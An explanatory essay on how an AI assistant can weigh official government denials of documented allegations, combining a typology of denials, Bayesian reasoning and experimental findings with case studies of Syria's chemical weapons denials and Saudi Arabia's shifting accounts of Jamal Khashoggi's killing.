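# How an AI assistant should weigh official government denials of documented allegations

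## What a government denial is and how much it can tell a listener

When a government is accused of using chemical weapons, killing people unlawfully or shipping arms in secret, it usually denies it, and sometimes the denial is true. Journalists, judges and historians have long had to decide how far to believe such denials. AI assistants now have to do the same, because people ask them what happened in a war or a prison and expect an answer in a paragraph or two. An assistant has no access to the scene. It has only conflicting texts, some of them from the accused government, which probably knows the facts better than anyone and also has the strongest reason to misstate them.

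Suppose a user asks whether a country's air force bombed a hospital last spring. UN investigators have concluded that it did, and have published photographs of bomb fragments, satellite images of the crater and interviews with survivors. The country's defence ministry has issued a one-line statement calling the report a fabrication. If the assistant answers that nobody can say what happened because the government denies the attack, it commits the error of false balance, which means presenting two accounts as equally supported when the evidence favours one. If it answers yes and leaves out the denial, it may well be right about the bombing, but the user doesn't learn that anyone disputes it, can't examine whatever the ministry offered in its defence, and will have some reason to distrust the assistant on finding the denial elsewhere. Routinely omitting denials would also seriously mislead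 users whenever a denial was true.

So the assistant should include the denial in its answer and give it some weight, but it is hard to judge how much. The hospital bombing is a documented allegation, meaning a claim of wrongdoing backed by evidence that people other than the accuser can examine. The assistant would have a different starting point if the claim were an unsourced rumour. The weight also depends on exactly what the government said, which the word "denial" often obscures.

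### Kinds of official response

In *Smoke and Mirrors*, the political scientists Morse and Pratt (2025) sort accused governments' public replies by what the government disputes. They use "denial" for a reply that disputes facts. In an absolute denial, the government claims the event never happened, as when Russian officials said in 2022 that the allegations of torture and executions in Bucha, Ukraine, were fabricated. A government can also accept that something happened but deny responsibility for it. After the Iranian military shot down a civilian airliner in January 2020, officials first blamed a mechanical malfunction. In a partial denial, officials admit some facts and contest others, often the scale of the event or who authorised it. The Bush administration, for example, blamed the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib on "a few bad apples".

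The other two strategies in this typology leave much of the factual record undisputed. In a validity challenge, the government attacks the law or the body that applies it. When the International Court of Justice ruled in the 1980s that US support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, the United States replied that the Court was a "semi-legal, semi-juridical, semi-political body". In an applicability challenge, the government accepts the rule in general but argues that circumstances exempt its own conduct, as Russia did when it claimed that it invaded Ukraine in self-defence.

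A listener can learn very different things from these replies. A government that says it struck a building because terrorists were inside has admitted striking it. Such a statement against interest, meaning an official admission that harms the state making it, is more credible than a denial. An assistant that reports "the government disputes the allegation" in every one of these cases leaves out the admission. It also leaves out that the Iranian officials disputed only attribution, the finding about who carried out an act, and not that an aircraft had crashed.

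For an assistant, it may be more useful to divide denials by whether anyone can test them, which Morse and Pratt do not do. A bare denial is an official statement that an allegation is false, with nothing in it that anyone can check. A checkable denial comes with evidence, access or a specific alternative account that others can test. Neistat (2017) gives examples of bare denials in *The human rights violators’ playbook*, a collection of government reactions to reports by Amnesty International. She was Amnesty's research director and so hardly neutral, but the quotations can be read without relying on her judgment. Asked whether the treatment of refugees on Nauru amounted to torture, the Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull called the claim "absolutely false" and did not elaborate. Myanmar's foreign ministry complained of "made up photos and made up captions" in a report on the Rohingya.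 This is a little closer to a checkable denial, since outsiders can examine a photograph, but only once the ministry has said which photographs it means.

UN human rights officials have used a separate category for bare denials. A 2008 UN Human Rights Council annex lists letters to governments about alleged violations of the right to life and classifies the replies. Algeria received two letters about deaths in custody, and the annex classifies its one reply as "allegation rejected without adequate substantiation". Afghanistan received one letter, about a journalist and the death penalty, and did not reply.

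### The arithmetic of a denial

How far should a bare denial move someone who already has evidence in hand? Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an exact answer once somebody supplies the inputs. Write T for "the allegation is true", F for "the allegation is false" and D for "the government denies it". Then

P(T given D) = P(D given T) × P(T) ÷ P(D)

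and the same formula holds with F in place of T. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(D), the overall probability of a denial, and leaves

P(T given D) ÷ P(F given D) = [P(D given T) ÷ P(D given F)] × [P(T) ÷ P(F)]

or, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The prior odds are how likely the allegation is, expressed as odds, before anyone takes the denial into account. The likelihood ratio is how probable the denial is if the allegation is true, divided by how probable it is if the allegation is false. Everything that the denial contributes sits in that one ratio.

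The numbers in this example are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. If the investigators' evidence makes the hospital allegation 80% likely, the odds that it is true are 4 to 1. If guilty governments deny such allegations 90% of the time and innocent ones 99% of the time, with confusion or silence accounting for the last 1%, the likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. Multiplying the odds by this ratio reduces them to about 3.64 to 1, so the ministry's denial lowers the probability from 80% to about 78%.

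The same calculation works for any other government response. The table adds three responses and a second starting point for a case where the evidence is evenly balanced.

| What the government does | Probability if the allegation is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 80% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a bare denial | 90% | 99% | 0.91 | 78% | 48% |
| Fails to deny | 10% | 1% | 10 | 98% | 91% |
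| Opens the site to inspectors | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 44% | 17% |
| Refuses to open the site | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 88% | 64% |

A bare denial tells a listener little because guilty and innocent governments are almost equally likely to issue one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* illustrates this with a standard example from the American law professor Richard Lempert. Blood at a crime scene is type A, and so is the defendant's. If half of the possible suspects have type A blood, the match is twice as probable if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. If every suspect had type A blood, the match would be equally probable either way and therefore worthless. On Lempert's account, it would not even be relevant. Other scholars object that courts do admit facts that fit both sides' stories equally well, because those facts help make sense of the rest of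 the evidence. That seems right for denials too, so an assistant has reason to mention a denial that shifts no probabilities, because the user cannot follow the dispute without it.

On these numbers, the government issues a denial about 92% of the time. The revised estimates with and without a denial, weighted by how often each case occurs, must average to the original 80%. Because denials are so common, a denial can shift the estimate only slightly, while the rare absence of one can shift it a long way.

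Opening the site is stronger evidence than a denial, because it would hurt a guilty government much more than an innocent one. It lowers the probability of the allegation from 80% to slightly under half, even before the inspectors report. The refusal figures are less reliable than the others, because an innocent government may refuse when fighting continues nearby, when the site is a military base, or when it resents being asked. If innocent governments refused 85% of the time instead of 50%, a refusal would raise the 80% only to about 81%. A refusal is stronger evidence when the government could easily have agreed, and judges consider something similar when a state withholds evidence that only it holds.

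A denial is not a sign of guilt, even if most guilty governments deny. Inferring guilt from a denial confuses "most guilty governments deny" with "most governments that deny are guilty", an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The *Legal Probabilism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an innocent person has a 5% chance of matching blood from a crime scene. It would be wrong to conclude that a man who matches is 95% likely to be its source. If he was only 1% likely to be the source beforehand, the match raises that to about 17%. As long as innocent governments deny at least as often as guilty ones, a denial may lower the probability that an allegation is true but cannot raise it. A thin rumour that starts at 10%, for example, falls to about 9% after the government denies it.

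The opposite mistake is to count one denial many times. Suppose the president, the foreign minister, the ambassador to the UN and seven other officials all say that the air force did not bomb the hospital. Applying the factor of 0.91 ten times would lower the 80% to about 61%. But this calculation requires the statements to be independent of one another once the truth is fixed, and statements read from one set of talking points are not. A California jury in the 1960s convicted a couple of robbery partly because of this error. A mathematician had multiplied the frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a ponytail and other traits to reach odds of 1 in 12 million. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968 because the traits were not independent, since men with beards often have moustaches as well. An assistant that finds the same denial in forty news stories should likewise count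 it only once.

All the inputs can vary between governments. If a government admitted half of its proven abuses, so that P(D given T) was 50%, its denial would lower the 80% to about 67%. Past conduct affects the calculation in this way, but a long record of false denials does not make the next one false, as Iraq's denials before the 2003 invasion showed.

### Governments that never comment

The 98% in the table applies to a government that stays silent when nearly any innocent government would speak up. Inferring guilt from silence requires care. Afghanistan's unanswered letter to the UN hardly supports that inference, because a diplomatic letter can go unanswered for unrelated reasons. Some governments also have a policy of neither confirming nor denying whole classes of claim, which is meant to prevent the inference.

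In *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for freedom of information, advises public bodies that their reply to a request for sensitive records should not let the requester infer whether they hold them. An authority must therefore give the same reply even when it holds no such records. In a 2010 case about the Metropolitan Police, a tribunal explained that once an authority has denied holding one record, a later requester is able "to draw the obvious conclusion, if no denial is then forthcoming". Another tribunal added in 2012 that there would be little point in refusing to confirm or deny only when the information was held, since the refusal would then amount to an admission. In a decision about the Home Office, the ICO likewise held that an authority must use this reply consistently across separate requests,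 regardless of what it holds.

A government that keeps strictly to such a policy says nothing whether the allegation is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the 80% stays at 80%. If it keeps to the policy loosely, its silence can be evidence. For example, if officials never comment on operations that took place but deny half of the false stories, "no comment" is twice as probable for a true allegation as for a false one, and the 80% rises to about 89%. An assistant therefore has to know how the same ministry responds to other allegations before it can infer anything from a silence. We would most expect a policy of this kind from intelligence agencies and special forces, and for allegations such as covert arms shipments.

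### How often accused governments deny

The 90% and 99% above are placeholders that would ideally be replaced with data, and some data exists for one of them. The "spiral model", an influential theory from the late 1990s in the study of human rights campaigns, describes how repressive governments come under pressure from abroad, and denial is the second of its five phases. In the countries that its authors and their colleagues examined, the accused government's first reaction was almost always denial. But "denial" in this model means refusing to accept that international human rights norms bind the government, typically by invoking sovereignty. That goes further than saying that a particular massacre did not occur, and is closer to a validity challenge in Morse and Pratt's terms. The model therefore supports the general impression that accused governments push back, but is weaker support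 for any figure about factual denials.

A student research poster at Florida State University provides a more direct count. For *Investigating Strategies of Denial in Response to Targeted Mass Killings*, Casillas and Boldt (2024) searched international news coverage, mainly from the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, for what political leaders said about mass killings by their governments between 1983 and 2017. They found denial in more than 80% of the cases they coded. The project was unfinished when they presented it, and the true share may be higher because they could easily have missed denials that appeared only in the local press. Still, the count is systematic, and they say such data are scarce in the field.

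Even a perfect version of this count would fill in only the top half of the ratio, how often guilty governments deny, because it covers only killings that governments did commit. The bottom half, how often innocent governments deny, is harder to estimate because it would take a list of false accusations, many of which collapse early and leave little trace. That missing rate can determine whether a denial makes an allegation more or less likely to be true. Suppose guilty governments deny 80% of the time. If innocent governments deny 99% of the time, a denial lowers the probability of the hospital allegation from 80% to about 76%. If they also deny 80% of the time, a denial changes nothing. If they deny only 60% of the time, perhaps because they ignore accusations they find absurd, a denial raises the probability to about 84%. The observation that "they always deny it" is compatible with all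 three cases.

### What denials do to people who hear them

Bare denials carry little information, but the people in Morse and Pratt's experiments did not ignore them. In September 2024 the researchers surveyed about 2,800 American adults, who read two invented scenarios set five years in the future. In one, news outlets reported that a foreign country's troops might have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government was rounding up members of opposition groups, and dozens of people were reportedly dead. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it had a history of obeying international law, and how its government replied. The government declined to comment, denied the allegation, or admitted the act and challenged either the law's validity or its application to the case. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a UN expert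 body. When the government had denied the invasion, the UN experts said that physical evidence and eyewitness testimony confirmed it.

Denials lowered respondents' certainty that the government was responsible by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, a third of a standard deviation. They also lowered support for punishing the country by 0.16, a fifth of a standard deviation, on an index that combined measures such as sanctions and public condemnation. That is slightly less than the effect of the country's overall record of compliance with international law. Applicability challenges lowered support for punishment more, by 0.28, apparently by making the act seem less outrageous, since certainty did not change significantly. Validity challenges had no clear effect on support for punishment and made respondents more certain that the government was responsible, as would be expected from an admission.

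Morse and Pratt measure each of these effects against the group whose government declined to comment, and declining to comment is itself evidence. On the illustrative numbers above, a perfect reasoner would give the allegation a 98% probability after the government declined to comment and 78% after a denial. The denial itself accounts for less than two points of that twenty-point gap. The experiment cannot separate respondents whom the denial reassured from respondents who thought worse of a government that declined to comment, so its results are not enough to conclude that the public is gullible. A third group that read nothing about any reply would have helped separate the two.

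In the invasion scenario, the government blamed separatists in the neighbouring country, while in the human rights scenario it simply said that the abuses had not occurred. The denial that named a culprit had about twice the effect on punishment (0.21 against 0.10). The difference was not statistically significant, but its direction makes sense. The story about separatists was testable in principle, though nobody in the scenario had tested it. A government can gain some credibility just by supplying details that could be checked, at least until somebody checks them.

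When the UN rebuttal followed the denial, the effect on punishment disappeared. Telling some respondents beforehand that critics had accused the UN of bias made no detectable difference. The UN's rebuttal to applicability challenges recovered only part of the lost support, about 0.1. Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with 285 officials from foreign and defence ministries, recruited through some 22,000 LinkedIn messages, and found much the same pattern, with a borderline result for denials. More than half of those officials were American and only 2% of the people contacted took part, so this is modest confirmation. An assistant that quotes the ministry's denial alone is likely to leave a reader less sure of the bombing than the evidence warrants. Including the investigators' physical evidence probably removes most of that effect, so the assistant can then quote the denial with little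 risk of misleading the reader.

An experiment on a real event, with participants living under the government in question, supports the same conclusion. In *Contesting Narratives of Repression* (working paper, 2019; published in the *Journal of Peace Research*, 2021), Williamson and Malik used Facebook advertisements to recruit about 600 Egyptians and asked them about a July 2015 police raid that killed nine members of the Muslim Brotherhood. Of those who read only that the raid had happened, 32% thought the police tactics were justified. The share was 14.9 percentage points higher among those who also read the security forces' account, which said the men had been planning terrorist operations and exchanged fire with the police. A third group instead read Human Rights Watch's findings that witnesses said the police had arrested and tortured the men before killing them, and that official photographs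 of the apartment showed no bullet marks or spent casings. These findings alone did not reduce support for the police. When participants read them with the official account, however, they cancelled its effect, leaving support statistically indistinguishable from the 32% baseline. On a second question, whether the police should be held accountable for the deaths, the cancellation appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

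The Egyptian police justified the killings rather than denying them. In Morse and Pratt's scheme, that makes their statement an applicability challenge, the type that UN rebuttals only slightly weakened. One plausible reason Human Rights Watch was more effective at rebutting it is that the police's justification depended on a gunfight, which would have left marks on the walls.

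## Syria's denials of chemical weapons use

Chemical weapons leave traces in blood, soil and metal, so outsiders could check much of what Syria said about them. Until Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, his government repeatedly denied that its forces had gassed people, and Russia, its main ally, backed the denials. Most of the dispute concerns three attacks, at Ghouta in 2013, Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and Douma in 2018. The bodies that investigated them had different mandates, and people on both sides have often mistaken a finding that gas was used for a finding about who used it.

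### Ghouta, August 2013

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and people began dying without visible wounds. Estimates of the dead vary widely, and Western governments usually give about 1,400. Within hours, Syrian state media called the reports of a chemical attack false. The Syrian and Russian governments soon turned to disputing who had used the gas. Vladimir Putin wrote in the *New York Times* that nobody doubted the use of poison gas, but he blamed rebels who wanted to provoke foreign intervention. Bashar al-Assad told Fox News that sarin, the nerve agent in question, was "kitchen gas" that anyone could make at home.

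A UN team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström was already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations when the attack happened. Sceptics have asked ever since why Assad would launch a huge gas attack a few miles from the inspectors' hotel. The question is fair, but governments do reckless things, and an argument from motive can't carry much weight against physical evidence. The team reached the suburbs five days after the attack. They interviewed more than 50 survivors and medical workers, collected 30 soil and other environmental samples, and measured the remains of the rockets. About 85% of the blood samples tested positive for sarin. UN News' *‘Clear and convincing’ evidence of chemical weapons use in Syria* (2013) reports the team's conclusion that surface-to-surface rockets containing sarin had struck three named districts.

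The UN inspectors did not name the attacker because the Secretary-General had sent them only to establish whether chemical weapons had been used. Their best evidence, survivors' blood samples, could show exposure to sarin but not who fired it. Identifying the attacker requires other evidence, such as where the rocket came from, who owned that type of rocket, and whose chemical process produced the sarin.

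The team did publish the angles at which two rockets had landed. Human Rights Watch traced those angles back on a map and found that the lines crossed at a Republican Guard base more than nine kilometres from the impacts. But Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, two American weapons analysts, then calculated that the larger type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres, and Sellström called that a fair guess. So the rockets that hit the eastern suburbs probably weren't fired from the base. The army also held ground much closer to the impacts, as the open-source investigator Eliot Higgins pointed out, so the short range doesn't clear it, although some sceptics thought it did.

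Several of the larger rockets landed, each able to hold more than 50 litres, and the known videos of that type being fired showed government forces. If rebels had made the sarin themselves, investigators should have found a small quantity and improvised weapons instead. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria, a separate body reporting to the Human Rights Council, wrote in 2014 that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile.

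The possibility that rebels used sarin captured from the army is harder to rule out. The commission found that the agent used at Ghouta had the same chemical hallmarks as the one used five months earlier at Khan al-Assal, where the dead included government soldiers. In its final report on 16 allegations (United Nations (2013)), Sellström's team found signs of small-scale chemical weapons use against soldiers at two other places. Rebels could have carried out those three attacks with a little stolen sarin. For Ghouta, they would have needed hundreds of litres, the army's rockets, and crews trained to fill them. That is possible but much less likely than an attack by the army. The commission said its evidence did not meet its threshold for naming a perpetrator.

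### Who was allowed to name the attacker

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared a stockpile that other countries then destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that oversees the treaty, conducted most later investigations.

| Investigators | Active | Could they name a perpetrator? | Standard or wording of the main finding |
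|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission under Sellström | 2013 | No | "Clear and convincing evidence" of sarin at Ghouta |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | From 2014 | No | "Reasonable grounds" that a toxic chemical was used at Douma |
| OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015 to 2017 | Yes | "Confident" that Syria was responsible at Khan Shaykhun |
| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team | Created in 2018 | Yes | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible at Douma |

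"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a standard that requires more than suspicion but less than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The OPCW explained that international fact-finding bodies consistently use this standard, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team also had limited power to attribute attacks. Its coordinator said in remarks published by the OPCW (2023) that the team could not determine individual criminal responsibility or make a final finding that Syria had broken the treaty. Syria and Russia called the team illegitimate, and Assad's government never let it into the country.

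### Khan Shaykhun, April 2017

On the morning of 4 April 2017, people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun collapsed with convulsions and pinpoint pupils. More than 90 died, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News. The Syrian foreign minister, Walid Muallem, said the air force had bombed a rebel arms depot containing chemical weapons, in a raid that began at 11.30 a.m. Russia's defence ministry gave much the same account. A week later Assad told the news agency AFP that the affair was "100 percent fabrication", which is hard to reconcile with Muallem's account.

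The depot story could be checked, and the evidence contradicted it. It implied that victims fell ill around midday, but witnesses and video placed the first casualties before 7 a.m. It also implied that the contamination centred on a wrecked storehouse, but the sarin was concentrated around a small crater in a road.

The chemical evidence was more damaging to Syria's denial. Syria's military made sarin by mixing an alcohol with a precursor known as DF, and added a compound called hexamine to absorb the acid released by the reaction. This process leaves characteristic impurities. The Joint Investigative Mechanism compared samples from the crater with DF that Syria had surrendered for destruction, and in its *Seventh report* (2017) it judged that the sarin had most likely been made with DF from Syria's original stockpile. Rebels making their own sarin would have been unlikely to produce the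 same impurities.

Russia objected correctly that no investigator had visited the town. This would normally be a serious weakness, because people linked to the opposition had collected many of the samples. The OPCW (2017) explained that its Fact-Finding Mission was allowed to determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, and that the danger of a visit outweighed anything it could add on that question, since nobody questioned the use of sarin or something like it. Material that the Syrian government submitted from the site also contained sarin. Anyone who claims the samples were tampered with must therefore explain the sarin in samples from both sides.

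Other evidence was less clear. The investigators' flight map showed Syrian aircraft near the town at the time of the attack, but no closer than about five kilometres. A military expert told them that a bomb could travel that far if the plane was high and fast enough. Postol argued that a device on the ground made the crater. The investigators' experts could not completely exclude that, but they thought such a device would have done more damage nearby. Hospital records also showed 57 patients admitted too early to have been hurt in the attack, which the investigators thought might reflect either staging or chaotic record-keeping. They published all of this and still said they were confident in their conclusion, which seems right. To stage the attack, rebels would have had to obtain sarin made from the state's own precursor and release it just as Syrian jets passed, and muddled admission times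 are common enough in a mass poisoning.

Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate two days before the report came out, and the Mechanism closed that November. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* lists the six attacks the Mechanism had attributed by then: four to the Syrian government and two, both with sulphur mustard, to a non-state actor, which the Mechanism identified as Islamic State. In 2024 the OPCW's newer team also blamed Islamic State for a mustard attack on the town of Marea. Because both bodies sometimes blamed Islamic State, their findings against the Syrian government are stronger evidence than if they had blamed it every time.

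Still, Islamic State was easy to blame, because Western governments and Russia were all fighting it. It may be more telling that the Mechanism blamed no one in five of its eleven cases, even though Western governments were accusing Assad of chlorine attacks throughout that period.

### Douma, April 2018

On the evening of 7 April 2018, 43 people died in the town of Douma, which the Syrian army was about to retake. Many of the bodies lay in an apartment block with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building. Syrian state media said that the rebels had invented the chemical attack to slow the army. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that a foreign intelligence service had staged it. Russia later brought 17 Syrians to The Hague to say that no chemical attack had taken place.

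Both governments also asked for inspectors. The OPCW (2020), in a draft that later leaked, noted that Syria had requested a mission and that Russia had promised to help it. Such an invitation counts in a government's favour, but less if access comes late. The inspectors did not reach the first cylinder until 21 April, two weeks after the attack and about a week after the rebels had lost the town. The delay was partly for safety, because gunmen had fired on a UN security team sent ahead of them.

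The Fact-Finding Mission reported in March 2019 that it had found no nerve agent, contrary to some early claims, but that wood and other materials near the cylinders contained compounds that form on contact with reactive chlorine. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* summarises the result as showing that the chemical was likely chlorine gas and that someone had tampered with the site. The mission could not say who was responsible. Nearly four years later, the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from Dumayr airbase had dropped both cylinders (OPCW, 2023). The team had used 66 witness statements, data from 70 samples and new modelling of the impacts.

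Between those two reports, some of the OPCW's own staff challenged it. In a leaked engineering assessment, Ian Henderson, an inspector who had examined the cylinders, concluded that they had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Emails and drafts published by WikiLeaks showed that a second inspector, Brendan Whelan, protested in June 2018 that managers had rewritten the interim report to overstate the evidence. He argued that the traces of chlorinated compounds were too small to prove much. According to notes of a meeting that month, toxicologists also doubted that chlorine would have made victims foam at the mouth and collapse so quickly. Many sceptics, remembering the false claims about Iraq's weapons, saw a cover-up.

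The OPCW replied in February 2020 with an inquiry into the leaks. It said Henderson had never belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had played a minor supporting role. It said Whelan had belonged to the mission, but had stayed at the command post in Damascus and had left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said that the two men were not whistle-blowers and that they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. He stood by the 2019 conclusions, which drew on three outside engineering studies whose findings conflicted with Henderson's.

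Much of this reply concerned who the inspectors were rather than whether they were right. Experts who break with their employer over a technical question deserve a technical answer, and a fuller one came only with the 2023 report. The team modelled the damage and found that the holes and dents matched a fall from a height, which they should not have if people had carried the cylinders upstairs. Anyone claiming a hoax also has to explain 43 real bodies, and chlorine residues in the places where a leaking cylinder would leave them. The team attributed the quick deaths to very high concentrations of gas inside a closed building. Together, this evidence makes a helicopter attack much more likely than a staged one, though Douma deserves somewhat less confidence than Khan Shaykhun, where the chemistry pointed to the state's stockpile.

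### What has turned up since Assad fell

Assad's government also denied for more than a decade that it was hiding chemical weapons. In 2013 it told the OPCW that it had them at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). It then amended its declaration 20 times as inspectors found gaps (UN News, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). After the change of government, the inspectors learned of more than 100 other places that might have been involved. Samples taken from buried barrels in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples in January 2026 contained a second one. In May 2026 a team visiting undeclared sites found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

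The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the bombs were of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and the rockets of the type used at Ghouta (United Nations, *UN / SYRIA CHEMICAL WEAPONS*). In June Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision in Syria since 2014. Ibrahim (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency, in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, that in early November inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

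Syria's new authorities say that the old government gassed civilians. In the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, their ambassador describes the recovered weapons as similar to those used in the old government's attacks. The people now in power fought Assad, so their account is weaker evidence than an admission against their own interest would be. President Ahmed al-Sharaa once led the Nusra Front, the jihadist group that some sceptics blamed for Ghouta, so he has an obvious reason to want his predecessor blamed. His government's less flattering disclosures are more credible on their own. For example, its army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after inspectors had been told about them.

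The munitions are better evidence than the speeches, since OPCW inspectors have examined them. Russia still doubts where they came from. Its delegate argued in September that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria, that Islamic State had used chemical weapons, and that the OPCW had not backed its attributions with verifiable evidence (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The first two points are true, and the new government had controlled the country for well over a year before the munitions were found. But the sites found in May were in the northern coastal and central areas, and Assad's forces held most of the coast throughout the war. Anyone planting the weapons would also have needed dozens of munitions of the right types. By October the new government had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's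 chemical program*, 2026), which may settle the matter.

Syria's earlier claim to have declared all its chemical weapons was therefore false. The find also weakens the theory that the rockets at Ghouta and the bomb at Khan Shaykhun were of types Syria did not have. It does not show who ordered either attack, and an empty bomb in storage does not prove that a similar one was dropped on a particular town. It adds almost no evidence about Douma, where the weapon was a chlorine cylinder. The OPCW's attribution team has not reported on Ghouta, the deadliest of the three attacks. Some of this may come out in court. Syria has detained 18 suspects and was preparing a first hearing in September, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Nineteen questions about Syria's original declaration also remain open.

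### What an assistant could have said at the time

Suppose a user had asked about Khan Shaykhun on 11 April 2017, a week after the attack. A careful assistant could have said that a nerve agent had almost certainly killed dozens of people, since doctors had described the symptoms and Turkish officials had reported sarin after autopsies. It could have said that a Syrian air strike was the more likely cause, and that Syria and Russia blamed a rebel depot hit by a bomb. It should have added that the time they gave for the raid was hours later than the first videos of victims, which is more useful to a reader than the denial alone. It should also have said that no international body had yet reported, and that the United States was not a neutral source because it had already fired missiles at a Syrian airbase in response.

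After the attribution report of October 2017, the assistant should have answered much more firmly. It could have said that Syrian government forces dropped a sarin bomb on the town, citing the Joint Investigative Mechanism. It should still have included the denial in a sentence, along with the objection that investigators had not visited the site and the fact that Syria's own samples contained sarin. By then, writing that "both sides blame each other" would have been false balance.

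Today the assistant can give the same answer with a little more confidence, adding that inspectors have since found undeclared bombs of the same type and that Russia still disputes where they came from. It should not extend that confidence to the other attacks. On Douma, it should say that the OPCW found reasonable grounds to attribute the attack to a Syrian helicopter, and that two of its inspectors disagreed with the earlier findings. On Ghouta, it should treat the use of sarin as settled and say that the rockets and the chemistry point strongly to Assad's forces, but it should present that attribution as an inference from the evidence, not as an OPCW finding.

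## Two denied killings: Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 and the Kabul drone strike in 2021

Saudi Arabia and the United States each withdrew a false account of a killing within three weeks, whereas Assad's government never withdrew its denials about chemical weapons. Readers can therefore compare what Saudi and American officials first said with what they later conceded.

### Khashoggi: from "he left" to premeditated murder

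Jamal Khashoggi was a Saudi journalist who lived in exile in the United States and wrote for the *Washington Post*. On 2 October 2018 he entered the Saudi consulate in Istanbul to collect papers for his marriage. His fiancée waited outside, and he never came out. Agnès Callamard, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, investigated the killing and set out the Saudi statements in the UN Human Rights Council's *Annex to the Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2019).

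| Date in 2018 | Saudi account |
|---|---|
| 3 October | Khashoggi left the consulate shortly after he arrived |
| 5 October | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman says the same and adds that he would know if Khashoggi were in Saudi Arabia |
| 8 October | The ambassador in Washington calls reports of a detention or killing "absolutely false, and baseless" |
| 12 October | The interior minister calls claims of a killing lies |
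| 19 October | The chief prosecutor says Khashoggi died in the consulate after a fistfight |
| 21 October | The foreign minister calls it a "rogue operation" by officials who exceeded their authority |
| 25 October | The attorney general says the killing was premeditated |

The first Saudi account, that Khashoggi had walked out of the consulate, could be tested because a man leaving a building in a large city should appear on somebody's camera. On 6 October the consul general showed Reuters journalists around the building and told them that its cameras had recorded nothing on the day of Khashoggi's visit. Street cameras had filmed footage that might have supported the Saudi account. It showed a member of a visiting Saudi team leaving by the back door in what appeared to be Khashoggi's clothes, which he then changed out of in a mosque. If he was a decoy, the team had prepared evidence for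 the denial in advance. Specific details make a denial easier to check, but a government can fake the evidence for them.

Saudi Arabia also invited Turkish officials to visit the consulate on 9 October, but its delegation reportedly said they could only look around, not run forensic tests. Saudi technicians then spent two nights in the building, and a commercial cleaning crew arrived on the morning of 15 October. The Turkish team entered that evening, stayed six hours and found surprisingly few traces of anything. By then they could learn little from the visit about whether the denial was true.

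Turkish recordings did the most to force Saudi Arabia to change its account. Turkey's intelligence service had at least seven hours of audio from inside the consulate, and by 4 October it had concluded that Khashoggi was dead. Turkish officials told the press on 6 October, and on 10 October a Turkish newspaper printed the names and photographs of 15 Saudi suspects. Saudi Arabia admitted the death 17 days after it happened. When its attorney general conceded that the killing was premeditated, he cited information from a joint team with Turkey.

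The Turkish evidence had weaknesses. Callamard heard only 45 minutes of the recordings and could not take a copy, so she couldn't authenticate them. Turkish analysts identified one sound as a saw, but she and her team could not tell what it was. The analysts had also initially thought that the Saudis had drugged Khashoggi and carried him out alive. Their later account was credible mainly because it matched the flight records and street camera footage, and because nobody had seen Khashoggi since.

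Saudi Arabia later took back part of its admission. When a Riyadh court sentenced eight men in December 2019, a prosecutor said the killing had not been premeditated. This is hard to believe, because in a recording made minutes before Khashoggi arrived, a forensic doctor on the team discussed how to cut up a body.

### The crown prince's role

Saudi Arabia still denies that the crown prince ordered the killing or knew about it. Callamard found "credible evidence" that warranted further investigation of senior officials, including him, but did not conclude that he had done either. She declined to draw firm conclusions from press leaks about CIA intelligence because she couldn't verify them. In her view, the Saudi state was responsible regardless of who gave the order.

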